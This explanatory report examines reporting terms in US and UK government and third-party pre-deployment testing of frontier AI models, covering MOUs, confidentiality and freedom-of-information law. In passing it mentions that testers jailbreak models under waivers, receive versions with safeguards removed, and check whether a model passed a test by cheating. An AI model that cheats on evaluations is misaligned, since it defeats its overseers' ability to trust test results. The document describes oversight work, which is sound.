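# Reporting terms in government and third-party testing of frontier AI models

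## Who tests frontier models, and what reporting terms settle

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing such a model, the developer often lets outsiders test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Testing at this stage is called pre-deployment evaluation. Developers also run their own tests, but governments, customers and the public have reason to want a second opinion.

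Most of this outside testing is done by agreement and is not required by law. Even the federal testing scheme that President Donald Trump ordered in June 2026 is voluntary. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly gives officials no authority to require a license before a model's release. What happens to the results therefore depends largely on the parties' reporting terms, which set who receives the results, when, under what confidentiality, and who may publish them. Few of these agreements are public.

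### The institutes and the private evaluators

The American government's testing body began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), founded after President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced the change, attacked "censorship and regulations" but still gave the center testing work. Its tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leading unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, such as those related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

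On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The center then took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which the press was using by October 12, as in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NIST's official page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list of tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

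By late 2026, CAISSI had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It had also stopped releasing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still publishes guidance on methods, including a draft on measuring how much a model helps its users, which NIST lists as open for comment until February 2027. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If they are right, findings that a developer expects to stay with a technical agency may also reach the White House.

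Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, became the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025 (UK AISI under either name). In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government tied the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. UK AISI has tested models since November 2023. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, and its testers had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they tried.

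Third-party evaluators are private organizations outside the developer. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task a model can finish unaided, among other things. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behavior, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. Developers use such evaluators for different purposes. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the developers' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes checking the developer's tests, for instance by rerunning them or reviewing their design, from testing the model by independent methods. Developers also bring in outsiders for expertise or staff they lack. The resulting documents differ, since a rerun produces numbers to compare, while a review of the developer's safety reasoning may produce only a written critique.

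### What an evaluation produces

A pre-deployment evaluation produces its output in stages, and "the results" can mean the output of any of them. Scores usually come first. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) defines an automated evaluation as one in which no human judges the individual answers. Another language model often grades them instead. A score means little without a comparison. Human experts scored 38% on the UK institute's open-ended biology questions, for example, so a model that scores 50% has beaten them despite missing half the marks. The transcripts are the full records of what the testers asked and what the model wrote and did. They can show an evaluator whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, refused the request or ran into a broken tool, and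 whether it passed by cheating. The evaluator then drafts a report interpreting the evidence, and the developer may see the draft to correct errors or point out confidential details. The final report may be published under the evaluator's name, kept private, or reduced to a few paragraphs in the system card, the document in which the developer describes a model's tests and safeguards.

Each stage loses information, and some of the loss is deliberate. SecureBio gives developers its results as summary statistics so that developers cannot tune a model to particular questions, and it withholds the solutions to its private tests. A developer with the final report can therefore be unable to check how the evaluator marked a given answer. Outside readers generally have less information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers' model reports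 should disclose about such tests. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to publish enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it.

### Management and the board

A report sent to "the company" still has to reach particular people. Management, meaning the chief executive and the executives below, runs the business and usually decides whether a model is ready for release. The board of directors appoints, oversees and can dismiss the chief executive. Most directors do not work at the company day to day. They meet periodically and rely heavily on papers that management prepares. A board can assign a subject such as audit or safety to a committee of a few directors, who then learn more about it than the other directors.

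Evaluators usually deal with the developer's research or safety staff. For a finding to reach the directors, someone on that staff has to pass it to an executive, and someone has to decide to include it in the board's papers, and at what length. A finding may not get that far, even if nobody intends to conceal it, because the staff fixed the problem or thought it minor, or because the board does not meet until after the release. But an evaluator or employee who writes straight to a board committee may bypass the managers in charge of the launch. Evidence that a developer received a report is therefore weak evidence about what its directors knew. The Frontier Model Forum treats outside assessment and company oversight as separate, writing that assessments can complement "corporate governance mechanisms" but do not replace them.

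### Five questions for every arrangement

The reporting terms of any testing arrangement come down to five questions.

1. Who is the addressee, the person or body to whom the evaluator must or does deliver its findings? When the US institute signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024, it planned to give feedback "to Anthropic and OpenAI", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*; the announcement names no office or officer at either company.
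2. When does the addressee get the results? SecureBio shows developers its report before publishing it, though its published principles do not fix how many days before, or require that this happen ahead of the model's release.
3. Who must keep the results secret? An evaluator that has promised to treat "all test results" as confidential could not describe them even to another evaluator working on the same model.
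4. Who has publication control, the power to review, delay, edit or refuse publication? SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information for redaction but gives them no authority to remove unfavorable findings.
5. Does the arrangement provide for board receipt, the delivery of findings to directors or a board committee, in full or in summary? A clause obliging the developer to send the evaluator's summary to its board's safety committee would do so.

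If no public document answers one of these questions, the answer is unknown. An unpublished agreement may contain the missing term, and directors may see results even when no agreement requires anyone to share them.

### Three kinds of secrecy

An evaluator who declines to discuss a test result may have promised the developer confidentiality. Evaluators handle unreleased products, so developers commonly require them to keep trade secrets, launch plans and sometimes the results confidential. Because this promise protects the developer, the developer can release the evaluator from it.

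Government secrecy differs from commercial secrecy because once officials have classified a finding, neither the evaluator nor the developer can make it public on its own authority, even if both want to. The June 2026 order provides for both kinds. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", which lets the government decide how much of them developers see. It also calls for confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure protections when developers give the government access to their models.

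A company's management may also limit a report to a few staff for security, commercial or legal reasons, without any outsider asking it to, and can lift the limit whenever it chooses. Different kinds of restrictions can also combine. If an agency briefs one employee with a security clearance on a classified finding, that employee may be legally barred from repeating it to a director who has no clearance.

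Evaluators also choose to withhold some information themselves. The UK institute does not disclose the details of its high-risk test tasks, to prevent misuse, and SecureBio withholds information that could help someone cause biological harm. A gap in a published report therefore does not prove that a developer or government demanded it. SecureBio commits to stating whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions.

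### Kinds of agreement

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written statement of how parties intend to work together, and is usually not legally binding. The August 2024 agreements were MOUs. Government bodies also sign MOUs with one another. CAISI signed one with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support testing of AI systems the government might buy.

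A research contract goes further and creates enforceable duties. It typically settles who does what work, who pays, who owns the results and who may publish them. American agencies have their own form, the CRADA, and CAISI has signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit. A nondisclosure agreement is narrower. It obliges one or both sides to keep specified information secret but need not commit anyone to run a test or report a result.

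An MOU can contain a binding confidentiality clause or accompany a separate nondisclosure agreement, so a document's title does not determine its legal effect. If an evaluator promises to share findings in a nonbinding MOU but promises confidentiality in an enforceable contract, it could be sued for breaching confidentiality, whereas failing to report would risk only its relationship with the other party.

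### How far to trust the evidence

Few agreements are public, so most knowledge of reporting terms comes from other material. The text of an agreement is the best evidence of what the parties promised. An official announcement is second best, because a government body stands behind it but its drafters choose which terms to mention. A published test report ranks third, because it may show who tested a model and when without giving the terms behind the test. A party's own account of its practices, such as SecureBio's principles, ranks fourth, because it is first-hand but the party has an interest in making those practices look good. Press reports rank last, particularly those that rely on unnamed sources.

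This order applies to terms. A published test report can be better evidence of what people actually did than the agreement, because they may not deliver the results they promised.

The renaming of the US institute in 2025 shows why press reports rank low. On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited two people familiar with the matter, but five days later Lutnick announced a different name. The sources may have described a real draft accurately, but a draft is a poor guide to the final text. Sometimes, though, press reports are the only source available. Officials finalized the voluntary testing framework under the June 2026 order in August, but the White House did not release it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Outsiders can read in the order what Trump told the agencies to design,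 but they cannot compare that with the terms the agencies settled on without seeing the framework.

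## What the US agreements of 2024 and 2026 say about results

The US institute's first testing agreements, the MOUs that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, are also unpublished. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* cites a spokesperson as saying that NIST withheld them because of "commercial sensitivities". Outsiders therefore have to rely on press releases, a set of slides and the contracts that NIST does publish.

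### The announcement of August 29, 2024

NIST dealt with access in one sentence, writing that each MOU "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. This is a weaker commitment than a promise to deliver the models. NIST did not define "major", so it is unclear whether a modest update to an existing model would count, or who would decide. It also gave no minimum testing period. Access after release helps reporting because it lets the institute retest a model once the developer has changed the safeguards.

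The agreements also provide for joint research on measuring capabilities and risks, and on reducing the risks. NIST added that the evaluations would further its own work on AI, so it evidently expected to use the findings for more than advising two companies. It did not say whether it could name a model or publish a score when using the findings in that work.

Only one sentence covers what the companies get back, saying that the institute "plans to provide feedback" to them on potential safety improvements, in close collaboration with UK AISI. NIST said the agreements provide for access and research, but it described feedback only as something the institute plans, so it is unclear whether the MOUs mention feedback. Feedback on improvements may also include much less than the results, since an evaluator can recommend a stronger filter on biology questions without sharing any transcripts.

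British officials would almost certainly have needed to see some of the evidence to help write this feedback, so UK AISI was a likely recipient from the start. The cooperation later depended on which US administration was in office. According to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration at some point asked developers not to share unreleased models with UK AISI, but had dropped the request by October 2026.

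NIST did not name a recipient for the feedback within either company or give a deadline for it, either in days or relative to the release date. It also did not mention confidentiality, publication rights or directors, or explain what would happen if a test went badly. The MOUs themselves may cover any of these points.

It is also uncertain whether the MOUs bind anyone. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called them "non-legally binding", but this is a reporter's description and not a quotation from the documents. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jason Kwon of OpenAI sent Jackson statements welcoming the arrangement, but neither described how the institute would report.

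### "Confidential sharing"

The clearest official statement about confidentiality came 19 months later in *NIST Artificial Intelligence Update*, slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisory committee. One slide lists what the center obtains through its MOUs: privileged access to models before and after deployment, "confidential sharing of evaluation results", and a waiver of the developer's terms of service. The stated purposes of the sharing are to improve safeguards and develop evaluation methods.

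So by March 2026 at the latest, NIST regarded sharing results as part of the arrangement. The slide does not specify who must keep the results confidential. A developer bound by confidentiality may be unable to publish CAISI's results, but if only CAISI is bound, the developer can publish whatever it likes, including only the favorable results. The slide also gives no time limit, though a score that could embarrass a company before a launch may be harmless a year later.

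The waiver matters because developers' ordinary terms forbid users to jailbreak a model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, and CAISI's testers have to do this. A company that has given permission for an attack would struggle to sue over it, even if the permission is in an MOU that is not a contract and creates no other obligations.

The slides date from March 27, 2026, a few weeks before NIST announced that it had renegotiated its older agreements, so they may describe either the original terms or the revised ones. The number of agreements is also unclear, because the entry reads "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA", which could mean three developers or three kinds of partner.

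### The agreements of May 2026

NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's list of AI policies from July 2025. NIST did not name the earlier partners, but a spokesperson confirmed that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. That made five developers with known agreements.

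It is unknown which clauses changed. The administration disclosed neither the details of the agreements nor any controls it expected to impose after a bad result, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. By May 11 the link to it led to an error page, and later to CAISI's own site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Removing the announcement does not cancel the agreements. Its opening paragraphs are still available in a short bulletin that NIST sent to subscribers.

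By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not break the figure down by developer or by whether testing took place before or after release. The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are public, but most of the evaluations have no such report, so the developer and the government are the only parties known to have seen the results.

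Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model could do. Without the refusals, the tester can measure the model's abilities, which someone who stole the model could also use. These results are more sensitive than ordinary scores because they describe a version the developer never intends to sell, and because they could show an attacker which defenses are worth breaking.

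The 2026 announcement also treats the government as an audience for the results. In 2024, NIST wrote about feedback to the companies. In 2026, it wrote that the agreements support "information-sharing", which is meant to drive voluntary product improvements and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition in AI. An official who wants to know how far American models are ahead of Chinese ones needs the scores even if the developer has nothing to fix.

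In the May text, "feedback" refers to what evaluators from across government, who may take part in the tests, regularly provide through an interagency taskforce. The text no longer mentions UK AISI or feedback to developers. Developers were still getting findings as recently as September 2025, when NIST (2025) credited work by CAISI and UK AISI with security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The May text doesn't suggest that this had stopped, but it contains no promise to continue.

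### More readers inside the government

Other agencies had an interest in the results before the first developer signed. On August 22, 2024, a week before the announcement about Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST's director was the last to sign an agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments. This one, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), is public. It expressly creates no legal obligations and was to run for five years.

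Under this MOU, Commerce leads negotiations with AI companies for access to models, on behalf of both departments. Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, leads testing for radiological and nuclear threats and also tests for chemical and biological ones, in classified and unclassified settings. A weapons laboratory could therefore examine a model whose developer had dealt only with the institute.

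The Department of Energy agrees to brief Commerce Department staff on classified conclusions only "as necessary and appropriate", and only if they have security clearances and a need to know. So the institute's staff, who are the developer's natural contacts, might not know everything the government has learned about the developer's model. The departments also expected to exchange companies' proprietary information, and left their lawyers to negotiate any agreements needed to limit its distribution. They anticipated some contact with industry, but set out no procedure for reporting a test result to the company concerned.

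The circle widened in November 2024, when the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members came from these bodies:

- the Defense Department, including its digital and AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA)
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
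- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

The institute chairs the taskforce. Its members develop tests and assess risks together, and attack models to find weaknesses. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

Agencies that test a model jointly may not all see every result, since one may lend a biologist for a single experiment and learn nothing about the rest. But according to the slides of March 2026, one of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to "key partners" in the national security community "for use in their mission space". NIST thus intended the findings to be used outside the group that produced them, and for purposes other than making the model safer. The NSA, for example, both protects government networks and gathers intelligence from foreign ones. If a model proved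 good at finding software flaws, the agency might value that ability for its own work while the developer was trying to restrict it.

The White House may have more direct access to the results than informal reports would give it. In October 2026 Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to co-manage the center: Michael Kratsios, who directs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Three of the center's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to them. People who manage a testing center can usually ask for its results, but the report relies on unnamed officials and does not establish that either man has received a particular finding.

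The public documents do not say whether a developer can object to a new recipient. A company that agreed in 2024 to confidential sharing with a small technical institute may have obtained a clause limiting further distribution, which the renegotiation may have removed.

### What NIST's public contracts provide

NIST publishes contracts for other AI work. These are the closest public texts to the testing agreements and show which terms NIST has been willing to use, but there is no evidence that the MOUs copy them.

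Members of NIST's AI consortium sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. NIST announced the consortium, a research group, in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and it had more than 290 member organizations by March 2026. NIST renamed it in May 2026 and then sent the original members amendments to the contract, so the 2023 template is no longer current. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the amended contract restricts members' public statements about the consortium to one prescribed paragraph, and a member who wants to publish an opinion article about it must send NIST the draft for clearance. These terms give NIST strong control over publication, but they cover publicity and not test results. The prescribed paragraph also includes the statement that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium", so the contract is a poor guide to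 agreements whose whole purpose is to evaluate commercial products.

Another contract, NIST's *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*, comes closer because it covers NIST's testing of other parties' models. Developers submit chatbots to the ARIA research program, and NIST has people use them, attack them and score the answers. The tasks are harmless, such as planning meals or discussing a television series without giving away the plot.

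The agreement treats the developer's access credentials and connecting software as proprietary. NIST may use them only for the research and must delete them within 60 days after the research ends, except for one copy kept to prove compliance. The chatbot's replies are non-proprietary, and NIST may publish them at its own discretion in anonymized form, together with the testers' scores and its own analysis. It may also share them with the other participating developers. The developer has no right to review a draft or delay publication.

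The developer has less freedom to publish. It may release its chatbot's replies once the project ends, but not the rest of the logs, such as what the testers typed. The contract also does not require NIST to send the developer a report. It lists an impartial assessment as the developer's benefit, but the developer might first read that assessment in a NIST publication.

These terms are nearly the reverse of "confidential sharing", probably because published results about meal plans don't give readers dangerous skills. NIST also bars developers from presenting the program as an endorsement, and states that its testing is not for oversight or certification. One clause that would fit a frontier agreement just as well preserves federal employees' existing rights to communicate with Congress, and to report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an inspector general,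 whatever else the contract provides.

### How the law protects results when an MOU does not

Even if an MOU is not binding, federal law limits what officials may do with a company's information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, what they learn on the job about a company's trade secrets, processes or operations. Offenders lose their jobs and can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The Act covers what officials learn through their own examinations as well as what the company gives them, so it can apply to test results. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company cannot sue under the Act but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

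The Act applies mainly to federal officers and employees, so it doesn't cover everyone involved in the testing. Most staff at the Energy Department's laboratories work for contractors, and those scientists' duty of secrecy has to come largely from their contracts. The Act doesn't cover British officials either.

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A promise in a nonbinding MOU can supply that assurance,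 so it would help protect a developer's information from release under FOIA even though the developer could not enforce the promise in court.

FOIA's exemptions normally allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. However, officials must usually withhold company information that falls under Exemption 4, because the federal appeals court in Washington has held that the Trade Secrets Act's ban on disclosure covers at least everything within that exemption. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies must also generally notify a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, and consider its objections.

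Exemption 4 applies more clearly to a developer's own documents than to the government's findings. If a developer sends CAISI an internal safety report, the agency has plainly obtained it from a person, but if CAISI runs a test and records that the model completed 60% of the tasks, the agency has produced the figure itself. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), an appeals court refused to apply the exemption to records of loans made by the Federal Reserve's banks, because the banks had generated the information through their own decisions. A developer would reply that the score reveals something confidential about its unreleased product. That argument is reasonable before the launch but weaker once any customer can run a similar test, though scores for a version without safeguards would remain hard to reproduce.

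The federal law on CRADAs would close much of this gap. It forbids an agency to disclose confidential commercial information it gets from its research partner. It also lets the agency protect, for up to five years, information from the joint research that would have been confidential had it come from the partner. The protection can include exemption from FOIA, so CAISI could withhold a score it had measured itself. But the March 2026 slides list MOUs and CRADAs as separate types of agreement, and the ARIA contract cites other statutes as its authority. The five-year protection may not apply unless a developer has signed a CRADA alongside its MOU.

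These laws protect developers from disclosure to outsiders. They do not prevent CAISI from reporting results to the company whose model it tested, including the company's directors, and the company can consent to publication. FOIA's exemptions also do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress.

FOIA may also be the best route to the MOUs themselves. "Commercial sensitivities" was the reason given to a reporter, not a ruling on a formal request. The law requires agencies to release any parts of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and releasing a clause that names who receives test results is easier to defend than releasing a launch date. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) invoked that rule to seek a different document, the text of the government's 2026 testing framework. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National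 Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the nonprofit sent its requests to four agencies on August 7 and had received no documents when it sued in September.

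## How the UK institute receives models and reports on them

Developers give UK AISI their models voluntarily, as they do in the United States. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several governments and leading AI companies recognized the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. UK AISI still has no legal power to demand a model, and giving it that power would require legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explained in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

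Ministers have left that possibility open. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two months later it was still relying on persuasion. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

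### What UK AISI says it will do with results

The UK government's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described "publicly accountable evaluations" and said the institute would make its work available to the world. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) published a narrower policy, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Under this policy, the institute aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The policy did not define "sensitive", which could cover both a dangerous laboratory technique and a result that would embarrass a developer. The institute also keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from using them to manipulate the tests.

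The policy is written as if developers will get feedback, but its terms mainly limit the institute's responsibility for that feedback. UK AISI gives no warranty that the feedback is accurate and is not responsible for a developer's decision to release a model. The policy does not specify a deadline for feedback, who at the company receives it, or whether it means the full results or only advice.

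UK AISI refuses to certify any model as safe. It says that the science of testing is young and has almost no agreed standards, and that its own tests do not cover every danger. It describes itself as a "secondary check" and not a regulator. A developer can therefore truthfully announce that UK AISI tested its model, but the announcement does not mean that UK AISI found the model safe.

In a later post on independent evaluations, the AI Security Institute described two jobs for an outside evaluator, verifying what companies claim about their models and being a "constructive partner" that helps them improve safety. These jobs can conflict when the evaluator has no right of access. A developer that dislikes a published finding can withhold its next model, and the institute has no legal means of objecting.

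The developer is also only one of the institute's audiences. From the start, one of the institute's three core functions was to exchange information with policymakers, international partners, companies, researchers and the public. According to the 2024 policy, the institute's work also informs British and international policymaking, so at least some findings are likely to reach people outside the testing team.

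### The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The British government has signed and published memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). All three record intentions and create no legal obligations. They are mainly about economic partnership, including the use of AI in public services, and cover safety testing only briefly.

The Anthropic memorandum is mostly about what the company's Claude models could do for public services. Anthropic said at the time that it would also work with UK AISI to evaluate capabilities and security risks, but that statement gives no terms for delivering results.

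OpenAI's memorandum covers information sharing in more detail. It provides for a technical program with UK AISI, meant to deepen both sides' knowledge of AI systems' capabilities and security risks. The shared information could include test results, general research or OpenAI's own findings. The memorandum does not commit UK AISI to sending OpenAI a report on each model, or OpenAI to acting on one.

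The arrangement with Google DeepMind has two documents, because the company also signed a separate research MOU with the AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind announced that under this MOU it would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two would produce joint reports and publications. Of the three companies' arrangements, this one deals most directly with publication, but it concerns joint research, such as work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. An agreement to publish research together does not settle whether the institute may publish an unfavorable test of a Google product.

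The announcements of these deals do not specify who must keep a test result confidential and for how long, or who has final approval of a draft. Those terms are probably set out elsewhere. UK AISI tested an Anthropic model in June 2024, eight months before the first of the three memoranda, so it must have done that test under some other arrangement. Shepparton News reported in August 2026 that the institute gets models under "voluntary agreements" with the major developers. The working terms of those agreements are not public.

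### Test results under freedom of information law

UK AISI is part of a government department, so its records fall under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which works much like the American FOIA. Section 41 of the Act exempts information that a public body obtained from someone else if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on. The exemption is absolute, so the department does not have to apply the Act's usual public interest test. The public interest still matters indirectly because it can be a defense to a breach of confidence claim.

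English courts can enforce a duty of confidence without a contract. The duty generally arises when the information is confidential in nature and the recipient knew, or should have known, that it was given in confidence. So a developer that gave UK AISI a secret under a nonbinding memorandum might still be able to sue if officials revealed it. But UK AISI could not use the memorandum to force the developer to supply its next model.

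As in American law, the word "obtained" makes the exemption fit less well for scores that the institute calculates itself. Transcripts fall somewhere between those scores and a developer's own documents, because the institute writes the questions and the developer's unreleased model produces the answers.

The department would have other grounds for withholding a score. Section 43 protects trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, and section 24 protects national security. Under both, officials may withhold the information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Section 27 applies the same test to information that another government supplied in confidence, such as results from CAISI. No such test applies to information from or about the intelligence agencies. These agencies include GCHQ, the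 parent body of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so a finding that UK AISI developed with the center may be exempt from disclosure.

The testing agreements may be easier to obtain than the results. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a tribunal held that a council had not "obtained" its airport's contract with Ryanair from the airline, because the two had negotiated it together. On that reasoning, section 41 would not normally protect the agreed text of a deal between UK AISI and a developer. The department could still argue that disclosure would cause commercial harm, but it would then have to weigh the public interest.

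### How British results reached the US government

In June 2024 Anthropic gave UK AISI the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before release. Anthropic said UK AISI completed its tests and "shared their results with the US AI Safety Institute" under a memorandum of understanding, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The two institutes had signed a partnership agreement that April.

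Anthropic, an American company, did not agree to let US AISI test its models until August, two months after the US government had received findings about one of them from Britain. A developer that wants to know who will see its test results therefore has to consider both its own agreement with the evaluator and the evaluator's agreements with other governments.

Anthropic announced the transfer, so it evidently had no objection to the public knowing. Its statement does not make clear whether UK AISI needed its permission, whether the Americans received transcripts, scores or a summary, when Anthropic got the results, or who at the company read them. The public learned that a test had taken place but not the results. In September 2025, AISI's list of research posts included the joint reports on a later Anthropic model and on OpenAI's o1, but no report on the June test.

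### The dispute over who tests first

In September 2026 the American side tried to control what reached Britain. The first sign came early that month, when Anthropic did not give UK AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time UK AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organizations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners.

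On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, collected the responses:

- A senior US official, speaking anonymously to Politico, said the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. "Because they're American companies," the official said, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.
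- A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.
- Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House gave neither outlet an official reply.

The official's claim about a standing policy is hard to reconcile with the report that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model to bypass UK AISI. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or earlier American reviews had finished in time for the British to also test the models. The request may not fully explain why Mythos 5.1 bypassed UK AISI, since Bloomberg had reported that the US government stopped Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

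It is also unclear how many models the request affected. On September 22, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had held back within a month. Neither company responded to Kelly. The evidence that Anthropic complied is therefore fairly good for Mythos 5.1 and weaker for Opus 5.5. There is evidence of the request to OpenAI, but little evidence of what the company did.

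The order of testing matters because UK AISI's findings may arrive after a model's release if the institute has to wait for US testing and the developer keeps to its launch date. Late findings can still help the developer strengthen its safeguards, but they can't affect the decision to launch.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that this request had been reversed. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose account of the story appeared in The Straits Times. The interruption probably lasted longer than the 17 days Cavanaugh and Camilleri give, since Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by September 9. Their figure is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories.

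The reversal removed an American objection but gave UK AISI no new right of access to models. Developers can still refuse access, and the White House could make the same request again. No public statement establishes whether UK AISI later received the models it had missed.

### How much UK AISI publishes

UK AISI publishes the most detail when it reports on a named model. Its 2024 reports with US AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 let readers connect a score to a product, although the institutes withheld some findings on biology. Open-weight models are the simplest to name, because anyone can download and run them. UK AISI doesn't need the developer's permission to test them and has no launch plans to keep secret. One comparison named GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that they matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

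In its first technical results, in May 2024, UK AISI gave separate scores for five models but identified them only by color. This let readers see that one model was better at chemistry than another, but did not tell customers which to avoid.

The Frontier AI Trends Report discloses less about individual products because it pools results from many systems. The UK AI Security Institute wrote that it wanted to show broad trends and not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Many of the report's charts track the best score so far without naming the model that achieved it. This hides some large differences between models. In one case, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier. That is encouraging for the field, but a business choosing between the two models would want to know which one had the stronger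 safeguards.

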